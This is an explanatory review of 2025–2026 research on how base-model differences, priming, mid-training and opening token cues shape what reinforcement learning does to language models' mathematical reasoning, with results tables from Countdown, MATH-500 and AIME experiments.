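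## Does changing the base model change what reinforcement learning does?

Qwen and Llama differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference makes RL work better on one than on the other. A stronger test is to change one base model in a known way, then run the same RL on the original and the altered copy. Several groups have done this since early 2025, mostly with Llama models of 3 billion parameters. Their changes made a large difference to accuracy and also affected length, though the effect on length is harder to separate from the effects of the training set-up.

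### Two models and a number puzzle

In Countdown, the number puzzle from TinyZero, the goal is to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Most people have to try a combination, see that it fails, and try another. The puzzle needs little mathematical knowledge but a lot of searching, so it is a good place to look for the benefits of backtracking.

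Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained the Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B base models on Countdown with the same recipe of 250 PPO steps, four answers per puzzle and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and correct formatting earned another 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

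To explain the gap, the team had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' answers:

- verification, which means checking a result against what the problem requires
- backtracking, which means dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, which means aiming for a useful intermediate result
- backward chaining, which means starting from the target and working back to the given numbers

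Before RL, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed them less often than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and still rarely backtracked. During RL, Qwen's accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more common, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

Later in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was still checking, but a search for reflective phrases would have found fewer of them.

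### Teaching Llama to backtrack

This is only a correlation so far, so Gandhi and colleagues changed the base models. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles while using certain behaviours and avoiding the others. They then fine-tuned each base model on 1,000 of these solutions for five passes, a step they call priming, and applied the same RL as before. Of the five sets of solutions, one contained only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behaviour, and one contained all four.

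After priming with examples of the right behaviours, Llama matched or exceeded the unprimed Qwen. But the fine-tuning might have helped for other reasons, such as teaching Llama the rules of the puzzle or the answer format, so the team also tried several controls.

| What Llama trained on before RL | Countdown result after RL | Explanation that the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% | |
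| Solutions showing all four behaviours | At least as good as Qwen | |
| Similar solutions, all with wrong answers | As good as with right answers | Llama was copying correct solutions |
| Solutions with no reasoning | About 30–35% | Practice with the puzzle and its format was enough |
| Placeholder tokens, as long as the real reasoning | About 30–35% | Writing more was enough |
| 8.3 million tokens of maths text rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen | Priming requires Countdown examples |
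| 8.3 million tokens of maths text poor in the behaviours | Limited improvement | More maths text was enough |

The placeholder control matters most for the question of length. Llama learned to produce meaningless filler as long as real reasoning and gained almost nothing, so extra tokens alone don't help a model. However, filler is a weak baseline, since ordinary step-by-step working would also beat it. All five sets of real solutions included backtracking, so they don't show how careful reasoning without backtracking would have done.

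The result with wrong answers is plausible because a solution that tries five combinations, rejects four and settles on a bad one still demonstrates how to search. RL can then reward the searches that succeed. The control rules out the idea that Llama needed correct final answers to imitate, though many of the steps in those solutions were presumably correct.

The experiment with maths text tests whether the effect extends beyond examples of the puzzle itself. The team sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into those that contained the four behaviours, which were rare even in mathematical writing, and those that didn't. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, then rewrote the documents in both sets as a question, a line of thought and an answer, and the team continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other. For the set with the behaviours,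 they told the Qwen model to include them in its rewrites. Llama therefore caught up with Qwen partly by training on examples of the behaviours that a Qwen model had written. Exposure to Qwen's style can't explain the difference in results, because the same model rewrote the control documents. The two sets could still differ in other ways, for instance if web pages that contain checking also tend to discuss harder problems.

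RL amplified only some of the behaviours that priming had added. In the version of Llama primed with all four, it increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Yet subgoal setting and backward chaining each survived when backtracking was the only other behaviour in the priming examples. So which behaviours RL strengthens depends on what else the model can do, as the idea of competing styles would predict.

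The team used a software library called verl for these runs. Liu and colleagues list its PPO code among those that divide the loss by answer length, a bias that could have exaggerated how much the answers grew. All the versions of Llama shared this bias, so it can't easily explain why some became twice as accurate as others.

### How much backtracking is enough?

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the missing comparison with careful reasoning that never backtracks. They wrote programs to generate solutions with an exact number of wrong turns. In a solution with two backtracks, for instance, the reasoning twice enters a dead end and returns to the last good position, then follows the correct path. They fine-tuned models on these solutions before RL. The models were already instruction-tuned, unlike those in zero RL.

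On Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B scored 37.6% after training on solutions without backtracking and 63.0% after training on solutions with exactly one backtrack. Qwen2.5-3B scored 38.9% and 69.7%. This comparison is better evidence that backtracking helps than the placeholder control, because both training sets contained real, correct reasoning about the puzzles. It also suggests that the two model families respond similarly once they start with similar habits.

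With three backtracks per example, however, Llama's score fell to 44.4% and Qwen's to 32.4%, below Qwen's score with none. On ARC-1D, a task of finding the rule that transforms a row of numbers, all three models in the study did best with no backtracking. On Sudoku, they needed examples with five or ten backtracks. The useful amount of backtracking therefore depends on the problem, and a base model that reflects more is not always a better starting point for RL.

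Without priming, RL on Sudoku got stuck at a reward of 0.1, the reward for a correctly formatted wrong answer. The model had learned to format its answers but had no successes to learn from. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar problem. Base models could not produce meaningful backtracking for RL to build on, so they were first fine-tuned on examples.

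When Cai and colleagues attached each solution to the wrong puzzle, RL almost stopped working, even though the text still looked like good reasoning. This agrees with the earlier placeholder result that the form of reasoning isn't enough without some connection to the problem.

They also primed models on wrong solutions written by copies that had already been through RL. These often helped about as much as correct ones, although on most tasks those copies reasoned linearly, without backtracking. So the benefit of priming on wrong answers may not be specific to the four behaviours. Any relevant reasoning in a suitable format may produce part of the effect.

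### What it took to make Llama resemble Qwen

A model that can do simple arithmetic mostly has to learn how to search on Countdown, but on ordinary maths problems lack of knowledge can also hold it back. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, tried to find out what Llama would need to respond to RL on these problems the way Qwen does. They applied GRPO to the Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B base models, using the hard problem set from SimpleRL-Zoo, 16 answers per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens.

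Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer and remained coherent. Llama's average response length rose sharply to the limit because it typically wrote a boxed final answer straight away and then repeated itself until it reached the limit. Since the answer came first, the checker could presumably still mark it correct, and the repetition was not penalized. Llama's accuracy barely improved, and on GSM8K it fell.

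The difficulty of the training problems may have contributed. Before training, Llama solved only 7.4% of MATH-500, even with four worked examples in its prompt, and training on the same hard set had already made Mistral-7B's answers longer without making them more accurate.

Wang and colleagues then mid-trained Llama on different datasets, using 20 billion tokens each time, and repeated the RL after each run. The quality of the web pages mattered greatly. Llama improved substantially under RL after mid-training on the refined collection MegaMath-Web-Pro. After the same amount of mid-training on another collection, FineMath-4plus, it improved only slightly, and its answers again repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

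They next replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and worked answers. Short answers brought no further improvement under RL. Long answers, which can include reflection and backtracking, brought a large improvement but made training unstable. Accuracy would suddenly drop while response length rose sharply, even with the length limit raised to 8,192 tokens. Adding a small amount of instruction-following data made short answers useful and steadied the growth in length, but did not prevent the collapse after training on long answers.

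Two changes to the RL set-up fixed most of this. A more detailed prompt smoothed the growth in length, although accuracy still declined late in training. The team then raised the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 after 200 steps and to 8,192 after 320. Under that schedule, length and accuracy both rose steadily up to step 400. So the long reasoning data made long answers possible, but the set-up determined whether RL led to coherent growth or a collapse. Someone who tried only the original prompt and limit might have concluded that long reasoning data makes a base model unsuitable for RL.

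For the final models, the team trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, and then on 20 billion more that included long reasoning, short reasoning or a mixture of both. After RL, the 3-billion-parameter version trained on long reasoning performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. Its answers were longer than those of the other two versions, but their length did not grow uncontrollably. At 1 billion parameters, the long-reasoning version did slightly worse than the others, so a small model may not be able to use long reasoning well.

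The versions trained on short or mixed reasoning were only slightly behind Qwen, mainly on harder tests. This suggests that most of the gain in accuracy came from the mathematics rather than from examples of long reasoning, though those examples still seem to have helped. The long version solved 25.8% of MATH-500 before RL, compared with 31.4% for the short one, yet it did better after RL. Checkpoints with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training also scored about the same before RL, but RL worked better on the 100-billion-token checkpoint. A base model's accuracy therefore doesn't fully predict how it will respond to RL.

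This is strong evidence that changing the base model changes the result of RL. It is weaker evidence about which change is responsible, because training on 220 billion tokens alters a model's knowledge, style and familiarity with question formats together. That is also more than 26,000 times the 8.3 million tokens that Gandhi and colleagues used. Part of the long reasoning data came from DeepSeek's reasoning models. To that extent, Llama learned the long style by imitating models that had already been through RL, and its own RL only had to make use of that style.

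### Better at mathematics, but not necessarily longer

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller version of this experiment and reached a more sceptical conclusion about length. They started from Llama-3.2-3B and a copy further pretrained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They made a third model by pretraining that copy further on NuminaMath problems joined directly to their solutions, the kind of data they suspect is in Qwen's pretraining. They then trained all three with RL, using Dr. GRPO, their version of GRPO without the length bias.

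The original Llama improved only a little. Both versions with extra mathematics improved much more, so the additional pretraining raised the level that RL could reach. When the team used ordinary GRPO instead of Dr. GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, much as they did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length without reducing accuracy, so a good part of the longer reasoning that seemed to come from the extra mathematics was caused by GRPO's loss function.

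The FineMath result is hard to reconcile with OctoThinker, which found that FineMath-4plus helped very little. The two teams used different prompts and RL recipes, and their FineMath models came from different training runs. A single RL run is therefore weak evidence for ranking pretraining collections.

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects of mid-training on RL. Applying RL directly to the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B base models produced modest gains on MATH-500 and left AIME scores near zero. Mid-training on about 27 billion tokens of maths, code and science alone raised Llama from 6.5% to 73.5% on MATH-500 and Mistral from 1.7% to 70.7%, and RL then improved both models further. They found that the longer chains of reasoning appeared during mid-training, before any RL.

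Runwal and colleagues conclude that mid-training is essential for RL, but their comparison puts the base models at a disadvantage. To choose the maths problems for RL, they used a mid-trained model that already solved 81% of MATH-500, and kept only problems that it got right exactly once in 16 attempts. They then gave the same problems to base models that could solve hardly any of MATH-500. Most groups of answers from those models must have contained no right answer. The results show that weak base models learn little from very hard problems, which SimpleRL-Zoo had already found, but not what the same models would have learned from problems they could sometimes solve.

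### Teaching short answers first

Fine-tuning a base model before RL can also make RL work worse. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH before applying their usual RL. They saved copies after 100 and 500 steps of fine-tuning and compared them with the original base model.

The fine-tuned copies started RL with higher accuracy than the base model, but they levelled off at lower accuracy and with shorter answers. The longer a copy had been fine-tuned, the lower it levelled off. In the copy fine-tuned for 100 steps, verification and backtracking never became as common during RL as they did in the base model. In the copy fine-tuned for 500 steps, verification declined late in RL.

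Fine-tuning on general conversation data before RL had a similar effect on accuracy. Without fine-tuning, the model averaged 49.6% on six maths tests after RL. The average fell to 44.6% with 20 steps of fine-tuning (roughly 10,000 examples), to 38.9% with 200 steps, and to about 34% with further fine-tuning. Most of the loss was on harder tests. After 4,000 steps, the score on GSM8K had fallen only from 92.0% to 87.7%, while the score on AMC 2023, a school competition, had fallen from 45.0% to 21.6%.

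This is good causal evidence because every copy began as the same base model and then received the same RL. It also bears on why reflection seemed to arise from almost nothing in Mistral-Small-24B. If the base model had no tendency to check its work, fine-tuning would have had nothing to suppress. One explanation is that the base model occasionally checked its work and fine-tuning on direct solutions made this rarer still, which would move a Model A closer to a Model B. The comparison on general data covers only the first 100 iterations of RL, so some of those copies might have caught up later.

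The other explanation is that fine-tuning made the model's answers less varied in general, leaving fewer alternatives of any kind for RL to reinforce. Some evidence favours this explanation. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes training two instruction-tuned models, one Llama and one Qwen, on several of their own solutions to each GSM8K problem, written with different problem-solving strategies. RL generally worked better after this step than without it, although Qwen gained nothing further from more than eight solutions per problem.

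Short examples can sometimes help. In most of the tasks that Cai and colleagues studied, short solutions from a copy of the model that had already been through RL improved a second round of RL. Those solutions were in the model's own style and came from the task it was about to practise. The solutions in the Mistral experiment came from elsewhere and may have pulled the model further from what it would naturally write.

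### Enough, but not always necessary

Gandhi and colleagues describe certain behaviours in the base model as both a "causal factor" in improvement and necessary for it. The causal claim is well supported for Countdown, because adding the behaviours made RL work and the controls exclude the most obvious alternative explanations. The behaviours were therefore sufficient for a 3-billion-parameter Llama on this puzzle, given that it could already do the arithmetic.

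Habits such as checking and self-correction may not be enough on harder problems. Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, collected maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 64 attempts, although it is a recent model trained to write out its reasoning. They point out that a model may know how to check a calculation and still not see how to split a hard problem into the right cases. They therefore added a preliminary round of RL, in which a second copy of the model compared each attempt with a reference solution and gave credit for partial progress. Afterwards, the model checked and corrected itself more often, and ordinary RL worked better after this round than after fine-tuning on solutions. So researchers can also strengthen these habits without giving the model examples to imitate, if the reward is more informative than right or wrong.

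It is much harder to show that the four behaviours are necessary. The unprimed Llama failed under one recipe, which lasted 250 steps, and as the example of Model B showed, a rare habit can look absent for most of a run and still spread later. Gandhi and colleagues came closest to testing necessity when they fine-tuned Qwen on solutions with no reasoning. Qwen then stopped exploring the four behaviours during RL, but the fine-tuning had discouraged every kind of written reasoning, so we can't conclude that Qwen needed those four in particular.

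Llama-3.1-8B is a partial counterexample. In SimpleRL-Zoo, RL made it check its work much more often, even though it had received no priming or mid-training beyond its developer's own. Its accuracy on GSM8K roughly doubled, to 79.2%. However, the circumstances differed from those of the smaller Llama in almost every respect.

| | Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B in SimpleRL-Zoo |
|---|---|---|
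| Training problems | Countdown puzzles | GSM8K and the easiest MATH problems |
| RL method | PPO | GRPO without the length bias |
| Answers per question | 4 | 8 |
| Length limit in training | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Verification during RL | Little throughout | Up three- to fourfold |

The length limit can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen reached 60% on Countdown under the same limit. Model size or any of the other differences could matter. The choice of problems is a strong candidate, since Llama-3.1-8B could already solve many GSM8K problems and so had many successes to learn from. Neither Gandhi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tried Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K. Until someone does, we can't conclude from its failures on Countdown and hard MATH problems that it needed priming to improve at all.

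The larger Llama is only a partial counterexample. Its rate of verification rose threefold or fourfold, so it was already checking its work at a measurable rate before RL. It also improved mostly on easy problems. Its MATH-500 score rose only from 13.6% to 23.0%, and it solved no more AIME problems than before. This result refutes the claim that a Llama model needs special preparation before RL can increase checking, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that the model must already do some checking. A low rate may be enough. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports a similar pattern in small models pretrained from scratch, where RL could build on about 1% exposure to a new kind of problem but not on 0.1%.

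## What does reinforcement learning change in the model's writing?

Giving a base model and its RL-trained version the same partial answer and comparing their next-token probabilities shows where RL changed the model's writing. Copying tokens from one model's answers into the other's shows which changes matter. Two papers from October 2026 did this with recent base models. Both found that the two models make similar predictions for most tokens, and that a few differing choices account for most of the gain in accuracy. The papers differ on whether those choices come in the first two tokens or throughout the answer.

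### Two tokens at the start of an answer

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that the Olmo-3-7B base model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied with how it began its answer. Their prompt ended without a full stop, so the model usually added one first. It solved the problem 72% of the time when it then left a blank line, but only 25% of the time when it just started a new line.

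After a blank line, the model nearly always wrote "Okay" and worked through the problem, whereas after a single line break it often wrote "Answer" and gave a result with no working. The gap between the two openings was still 47 points on problems that the model had started both ways, so a tendency to leave a blank line on easier problems would not fully explain it.

To test whether the opening causes the difference, the team used prefilling, which means supplying the first tokens of an answer and letting the model write the rest. The model's parameters stay the same. If x is the prompt, c the opening and y everything after it, then

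p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c).

RL could change how often the model chooses a particular opening or how it continues from there. Prefilling fixes the opening, so it shows what the base model can already do from that point.

Wang and colleagues use the term "token cue" for an opening that works, and they found a way to choose cues without knowing the right answers. They took the base model's 20 most likely openings and used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems. They then picked the opening whose final answers agreed most. They measured agreement by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples giving each answer. Entropy is 0 if all 16 samples agree and 4 if they all differ. Agreement is a reasonable substitute for accuracy because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. When the team tried 500 openings on Olmo, the chosen one scored within 1.1 points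 of the best.

For Olmo, the cue was a single token containing a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, it was "Alright" and a comma. The table's last column gives the cue's gain as a share of RL's gain.

| Base model and test | No cue | With cue | After RL | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
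| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, AMC 2023 | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% | 103% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 96% |

On MATH-500, adding a two-token cue improved each base model about as much as RL did. Without the cue, the Olmo base model often didn't attempt a solution, so part of its gain came from getting it to try. In this respect the cue works much like a better template. As with the templates that Liu and colleagues compared, some of what looks like learning is recovery from a poor starting point.

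### How RL changes the opening

Training both base models on MATH with GRPO for 300 steps raised the probability of the cue from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. GRPO amplified a cue that both models already produced. With 16 answers per question, about 91% of Olmo's groups and 48% of Qwen's would contain the cue at the start of training, so GRPO had many chances to reward it.

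The advantage was also large. Olmo's answers were right 72% of the time when they began with a blank line and 29% of the time when they didn't. In the simplified training of Models A and B, the odds of beginning with a blank line would multiply by about 2.4 each round.

Some openings work well but are too rare for RL to reinforce. Olmo scored 74.9% on MATH-500 when the team started its answers with "Okay", without the full stop and blank line first. But the base model gave that token a probability of about 0.000013 at the start of an answer. At that rate, it would appear about twice among the 153,600 answers in a 300-step run.

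To see where else RL had changed the model, Wang and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same text and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed at each position. The difference peaked at the first two tokens and was small after that. They then had one Olmo model write the opening, up to two tokens after the first blank line, and the other write the rest.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 accuracy | Mean length in tokens |
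|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% | 4,625 |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% | 8,380 |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7% | 6,831 |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% | 9,408 |

On MATH-500, the opening accounts for all of the gain in accuracy but just under half of the growth in length. When both models continued from the same RL-written opening, the RL model wrote about 2,600 more tokens than the base model and was no more accurate. The small differences later in the answer evidently add up to a longer answer. The extra length may help on harder problems, since the RL model clearly beat the cued base model on AIME.

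In one larger model, RL made the better opening common under the training prompt, but the model often failed to use it under a different prompt. This model, an Olmo-3-32B that the team trained with RL, scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with its training prompt. With the other prompt, it scored 54.3%, and only 23% of its answers contained a phrase associated with checking. Supplying the cue under that second prompt raised accuracy to 92.4% and the share of answers with checking phrases to 99%.

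### Longer answers that are no better

The cue raised Olmo's mean response length on MATH-500 from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Both averages are inflated by answers that ran to the limit of 31,744 tokens, which were 12% of answers without the cue and 16% with it. Excluding those answers, the mean rose from roughly 1,100 tokens to 1,900, a larger proportional increase than the overall averages suggest.

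Extra length doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. Some of the other likely openings led to answers about twice as long as those from "Okay", but these were less accurate than answers with no cue. The team also tried ten openings made with random tokens. All ten made answers longer, but none came close to the accuracy of "Okay". The longest answers came from "marginBottom", a term from web-page code. They averaged 11,540 tokens with an accuracy of 33%, and a third of them hit the length limit.

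The team also cut off every answer at various lengths and counted only those that had reached a result by then. The cue already helped at 1,000 tokens, so its benefit doesn't depend on allowing very long answers.

The content of the extra text matters more. Checking phrases appeared in 97% of the answers that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To", a more textbook-like opening. These counts come from keyword searches, which can miscount checking. Still, the cued base model used phrases for checking and backtracking about as often as the RL model did, so RL wasn't needed to produce that style in Olmo.

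### Making "Chicken" a cue for reasoning

"Okay" isn't an instruction to reason, so Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation of its effect in Olmo's mid-training data. The data includes about 149,000 synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by other models, and 83% of them begin with "Okay".

To test whether this association gives the word its effect, they edited the data and repeated part of the mid-training. All three runs had the same starting checkpoint, document order and random seed. The first used the original 10-billion-token mixture. In the second, "chicken" replaced "okay" everywhere. The third kept that change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a set of short question-and-answer documents. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy when each word is supplied after a full stop and a blank line.

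| Mid-training data | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Chicken" replaces "okay" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| "Chicken" replaces "okay", and "Okay" introduces questions | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

With the original data, a model prompted with "Chicken" and asked to factor an expression made up a problem about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. In ordinary sentences about food, it still used "chicken" to mean the bird. The scores are low because these runs used a tenth of the usual mid-training. When the team edited the full 100 billion tokens, the model prompted with "Chicken" scored 76.9%, compared with 18.2% without the edit.

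The experiment shows that training data can turn an arbitrary word into a cue for reasoning and can remove that effect from an existing cue. A similar edit made the instruction "Think duck duck goose" about as effective as "Think step by step". These changes took few examples. In SmolLM3-3B, traces made up only 0.55% of the tokens in the final training stage, yet editing them raised accuracy with "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%.

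This does not prove that the traces taught Olmo to reason, because all three versions of the data contained them. "Okay" also kept its effect after the team removed the word from the mid-training data. The word already improved accuracy at the end of ordinary pretraining, so part of the association formed before Olmo was trained on the traces.

The edit cut the probability of "Okay" after a blank line from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, although the model still reasoned well when someone supplied the word. A habit can therefore remain in a model but be too rare for RL to reinforce. RL on the last version of the model would presumably strengthen "Chicken" instead, since that model already wrote it 19% of the time after a blank line.

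The effect of a cue depends on the base model, as expected if cues are learned associations. No tested opening raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy above 2% with Olmo's prompt. With four worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 18.7%. Adding "Okay" then lengthened its answers from 2,880 to 4,718 tokens and lowered its accuracy to 15.3%. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model whose answers didn't clearly grow longer in SimpleRL-Zoo, "Okay" left the length at about 800 tokens and slightly reduced accuracy.

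### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

MATH-500 is now an easy test for these models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and found that the opening mattered much less. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% and its median answer length from 521 tokens to 3,917.

The first experiment tested whether RL merely makes the base model's most probable answers more probable. Power sampling does this without training or reward. It aims to draw whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to a power, here the fourth, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as likely to be drawn. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. On AIME, it gave no consistent gain, and the share of answers with no final result rose from 12%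 to 22%.

That failure makes sense on hard problems, where a base model's most probable answer is usually wrong. RL uses the reward to select among the answers, so it doesn't simply favour those that were already common. But the test used a limit of 8,192 tokens and one setting of the method, so a better-tuned version might do more.

The team's other experiment used both models to generate each answer. At each step, the program compared the two models' most likely next tokens, given the text so far. If the tokens matched, it sampled from the base model as usual. If they differed, it used the RL model's most likely token. They differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times per answer.

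| What wrote the answer | AIME accuracy | Share of RL's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, using the base model's favourite token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model with the RL model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 100% |

Borrowed tokens also reproduced nearly all of the growth in length. Answers averaged 3,248 tokens from the base model, 6,217 with borrowed tokens and 6,504 from the RL model. The base model still wrote 96% of the tokens in the answers with borrowed tokens. Each borrowed token becomes part of the text that the base model continues from, so a few early ones can change thousands of later tokens.

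Every one of these combined answers began with "Alright", and the base model recovered about a third of the gain when given only that word to start with. That share is a rough estimate, because extending the opening to "Alright, I", which is closer to how the RL model begins, recovered only 17%, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across repeated runs. The later tokens added another 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6), so the opening alone clearly wasn't enough on these problems.

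The 4% figure includes every token that differed, whether or not it mattered. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary wording, for example from "perhaps" to "maybe". Many of them may not have helped, and replacing far fewer tokens might have been enough.

### Why inserting "Wait" fails

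Openings and pause words such as "Wait" made up only 2% of those replacements, but some seem to have been decisive. One problem was to count the pairs of integers that satisfy an equation. The base model could split the solutions into two families, but it never checked whether they overlapped, and it failed all 16 attempts. In one combined answer, the model counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new section, but the RL model's was "Wait". The check for overlap that followed, most of which the base model wrote, found one pair in both families and gave the correct total of 117.

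The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, and the base model 0.3 times. The RL model's answers were twice as long, so the rate per token rose almost tenfold. Making the base model write "Wait" more often did not help. Forcing the word wherever the model started a new section after a formula lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the model's five most probable tokens, and all 282 answers that received six or more insertions were wrong.

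Some of those 282 answers may have been going badly anyway, since "Wait" is more likely to come up as a possible next word when a model is struggling. But the rule also lowered overall accuracy, to 6.3%. Asking a model to reconsider did help in the experiments by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, but they asked after the model had completed its answer, and a pause in the middle of sound reasoning can cause errors.

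A well-placed "Wait" doesn't always lead to a correct answer. On one geometry problem, the RL model's token led to doubt about an assumption that was wrong, but the combined answer still relied on it and was incorrect.

### Why the two papers disagree about the opening

Wang and colleagues found that a good opening recovers all of RL's gain on MATH-500, while Zhang and colleagues found that it recovers about a third of the gain on AIME. Problem difficulty explains part of this difference. In Olmo, the cue recovered 109% of the gain on MATH-500, 81% on AMC and about half on AIME. The base model mostly needs to start working through an easy problem, but it can still go wrong at many later points in a hard one.

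But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the cue also recovered all or nearly all of Qwen3-14B's gain on AIME. That model is larger, so it may need less help after a good start. Its RL was also fairly light, with 300 steps on MATH problems and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, so it may have added little beyond a better opening. Olmo's released RL version gained much more on AIME, and the cue fell well short of recovering that gain.

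The studies also used different length limits in testing, 31,744 tokens in one and 8,192 in the other. A tight limit penalises openings that lead to long reasoning, so it could have made "Alright" look less useful. It would also have penalised the RL model, whose answers averaged 6,504 tokens, so it could have either raised or lowered the opening's share of the gain.

Both teams also trained the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, but the resulting models wrote very differently. Wang and colleagues' model came to start most of its answers with "To", and almost none of its MATH-500 answers contained "wait" or similar words. Zhang and colleagues' model started its answers with "Alright" and wrote "Wait" several times per AIME answer. The two runs used different prompts and training problems, and the tests differed in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that a base model contains several styles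 that RL could amplify, and that the training set-up helps determine which one it amplifies.

### Learning when to use a skill

The replacement experiment shows which tokens RL changes but not what the model has learned. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that the base model already has individual reasoning skills, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that RL teaches it when to use them.

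The researchers tested this by changing the base model's internal activations. They grouped sentences from a trained model's answers by their activations into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they found a direction that pushed the base model towards it. As the base model wrote, the trained model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which direction to apply.

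Steering just 5% to 12% of tokens in four Qwen2.5 base models recovered about 76% of the gain that RL gave their Open-Reasoner-Zero versions on school and competition maths. Choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery to between 20% and 28%, and steering in random directions made the base model worse. For models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, the same method recovered only 11% of the gain. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly organises skills the base model already has, while imitation can add new ones.

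For the larger model pairs, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, steering recovered about 90% of the gain on GSM8K but only 49% to 60% on the MATH problems, which is below the average. The directions also don't come purely from the base model, because the team trained them to reproduce the trained model's next tokens. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about the very long reasoning that RL often produces.

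Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty was a very good guide to where RL had changed its probabilities most. If they picked one of those positions and one other position at random, the base model was more uncertain at the changed one about 95% of the time. But resampling at such positions didn't help, and neither did inserting fixed words at similar ones. So the base model's uncertainty shows where a decision is needed but not which one to make. This doesn't refute the claim that RL teaches "when", because the timing in Venhoff's method includes choosing the right kind of step, but it does mean that "when" covers a good deal of mathematical judgement.

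### Habits that came from other reasoning models

All these experiments attribute a behaviour to the base model if it appears before RL, which can be misleading for recent models. Some of the reasoning traces that Ettinger and colleagues put into Olmo's mid-training data came from QwQ, a Qwen model already trained with RL. When RL then makes "Okay" more common in Olmo, it amplifies a behaviour that Olmo learned partly from an RL-trained model's output.

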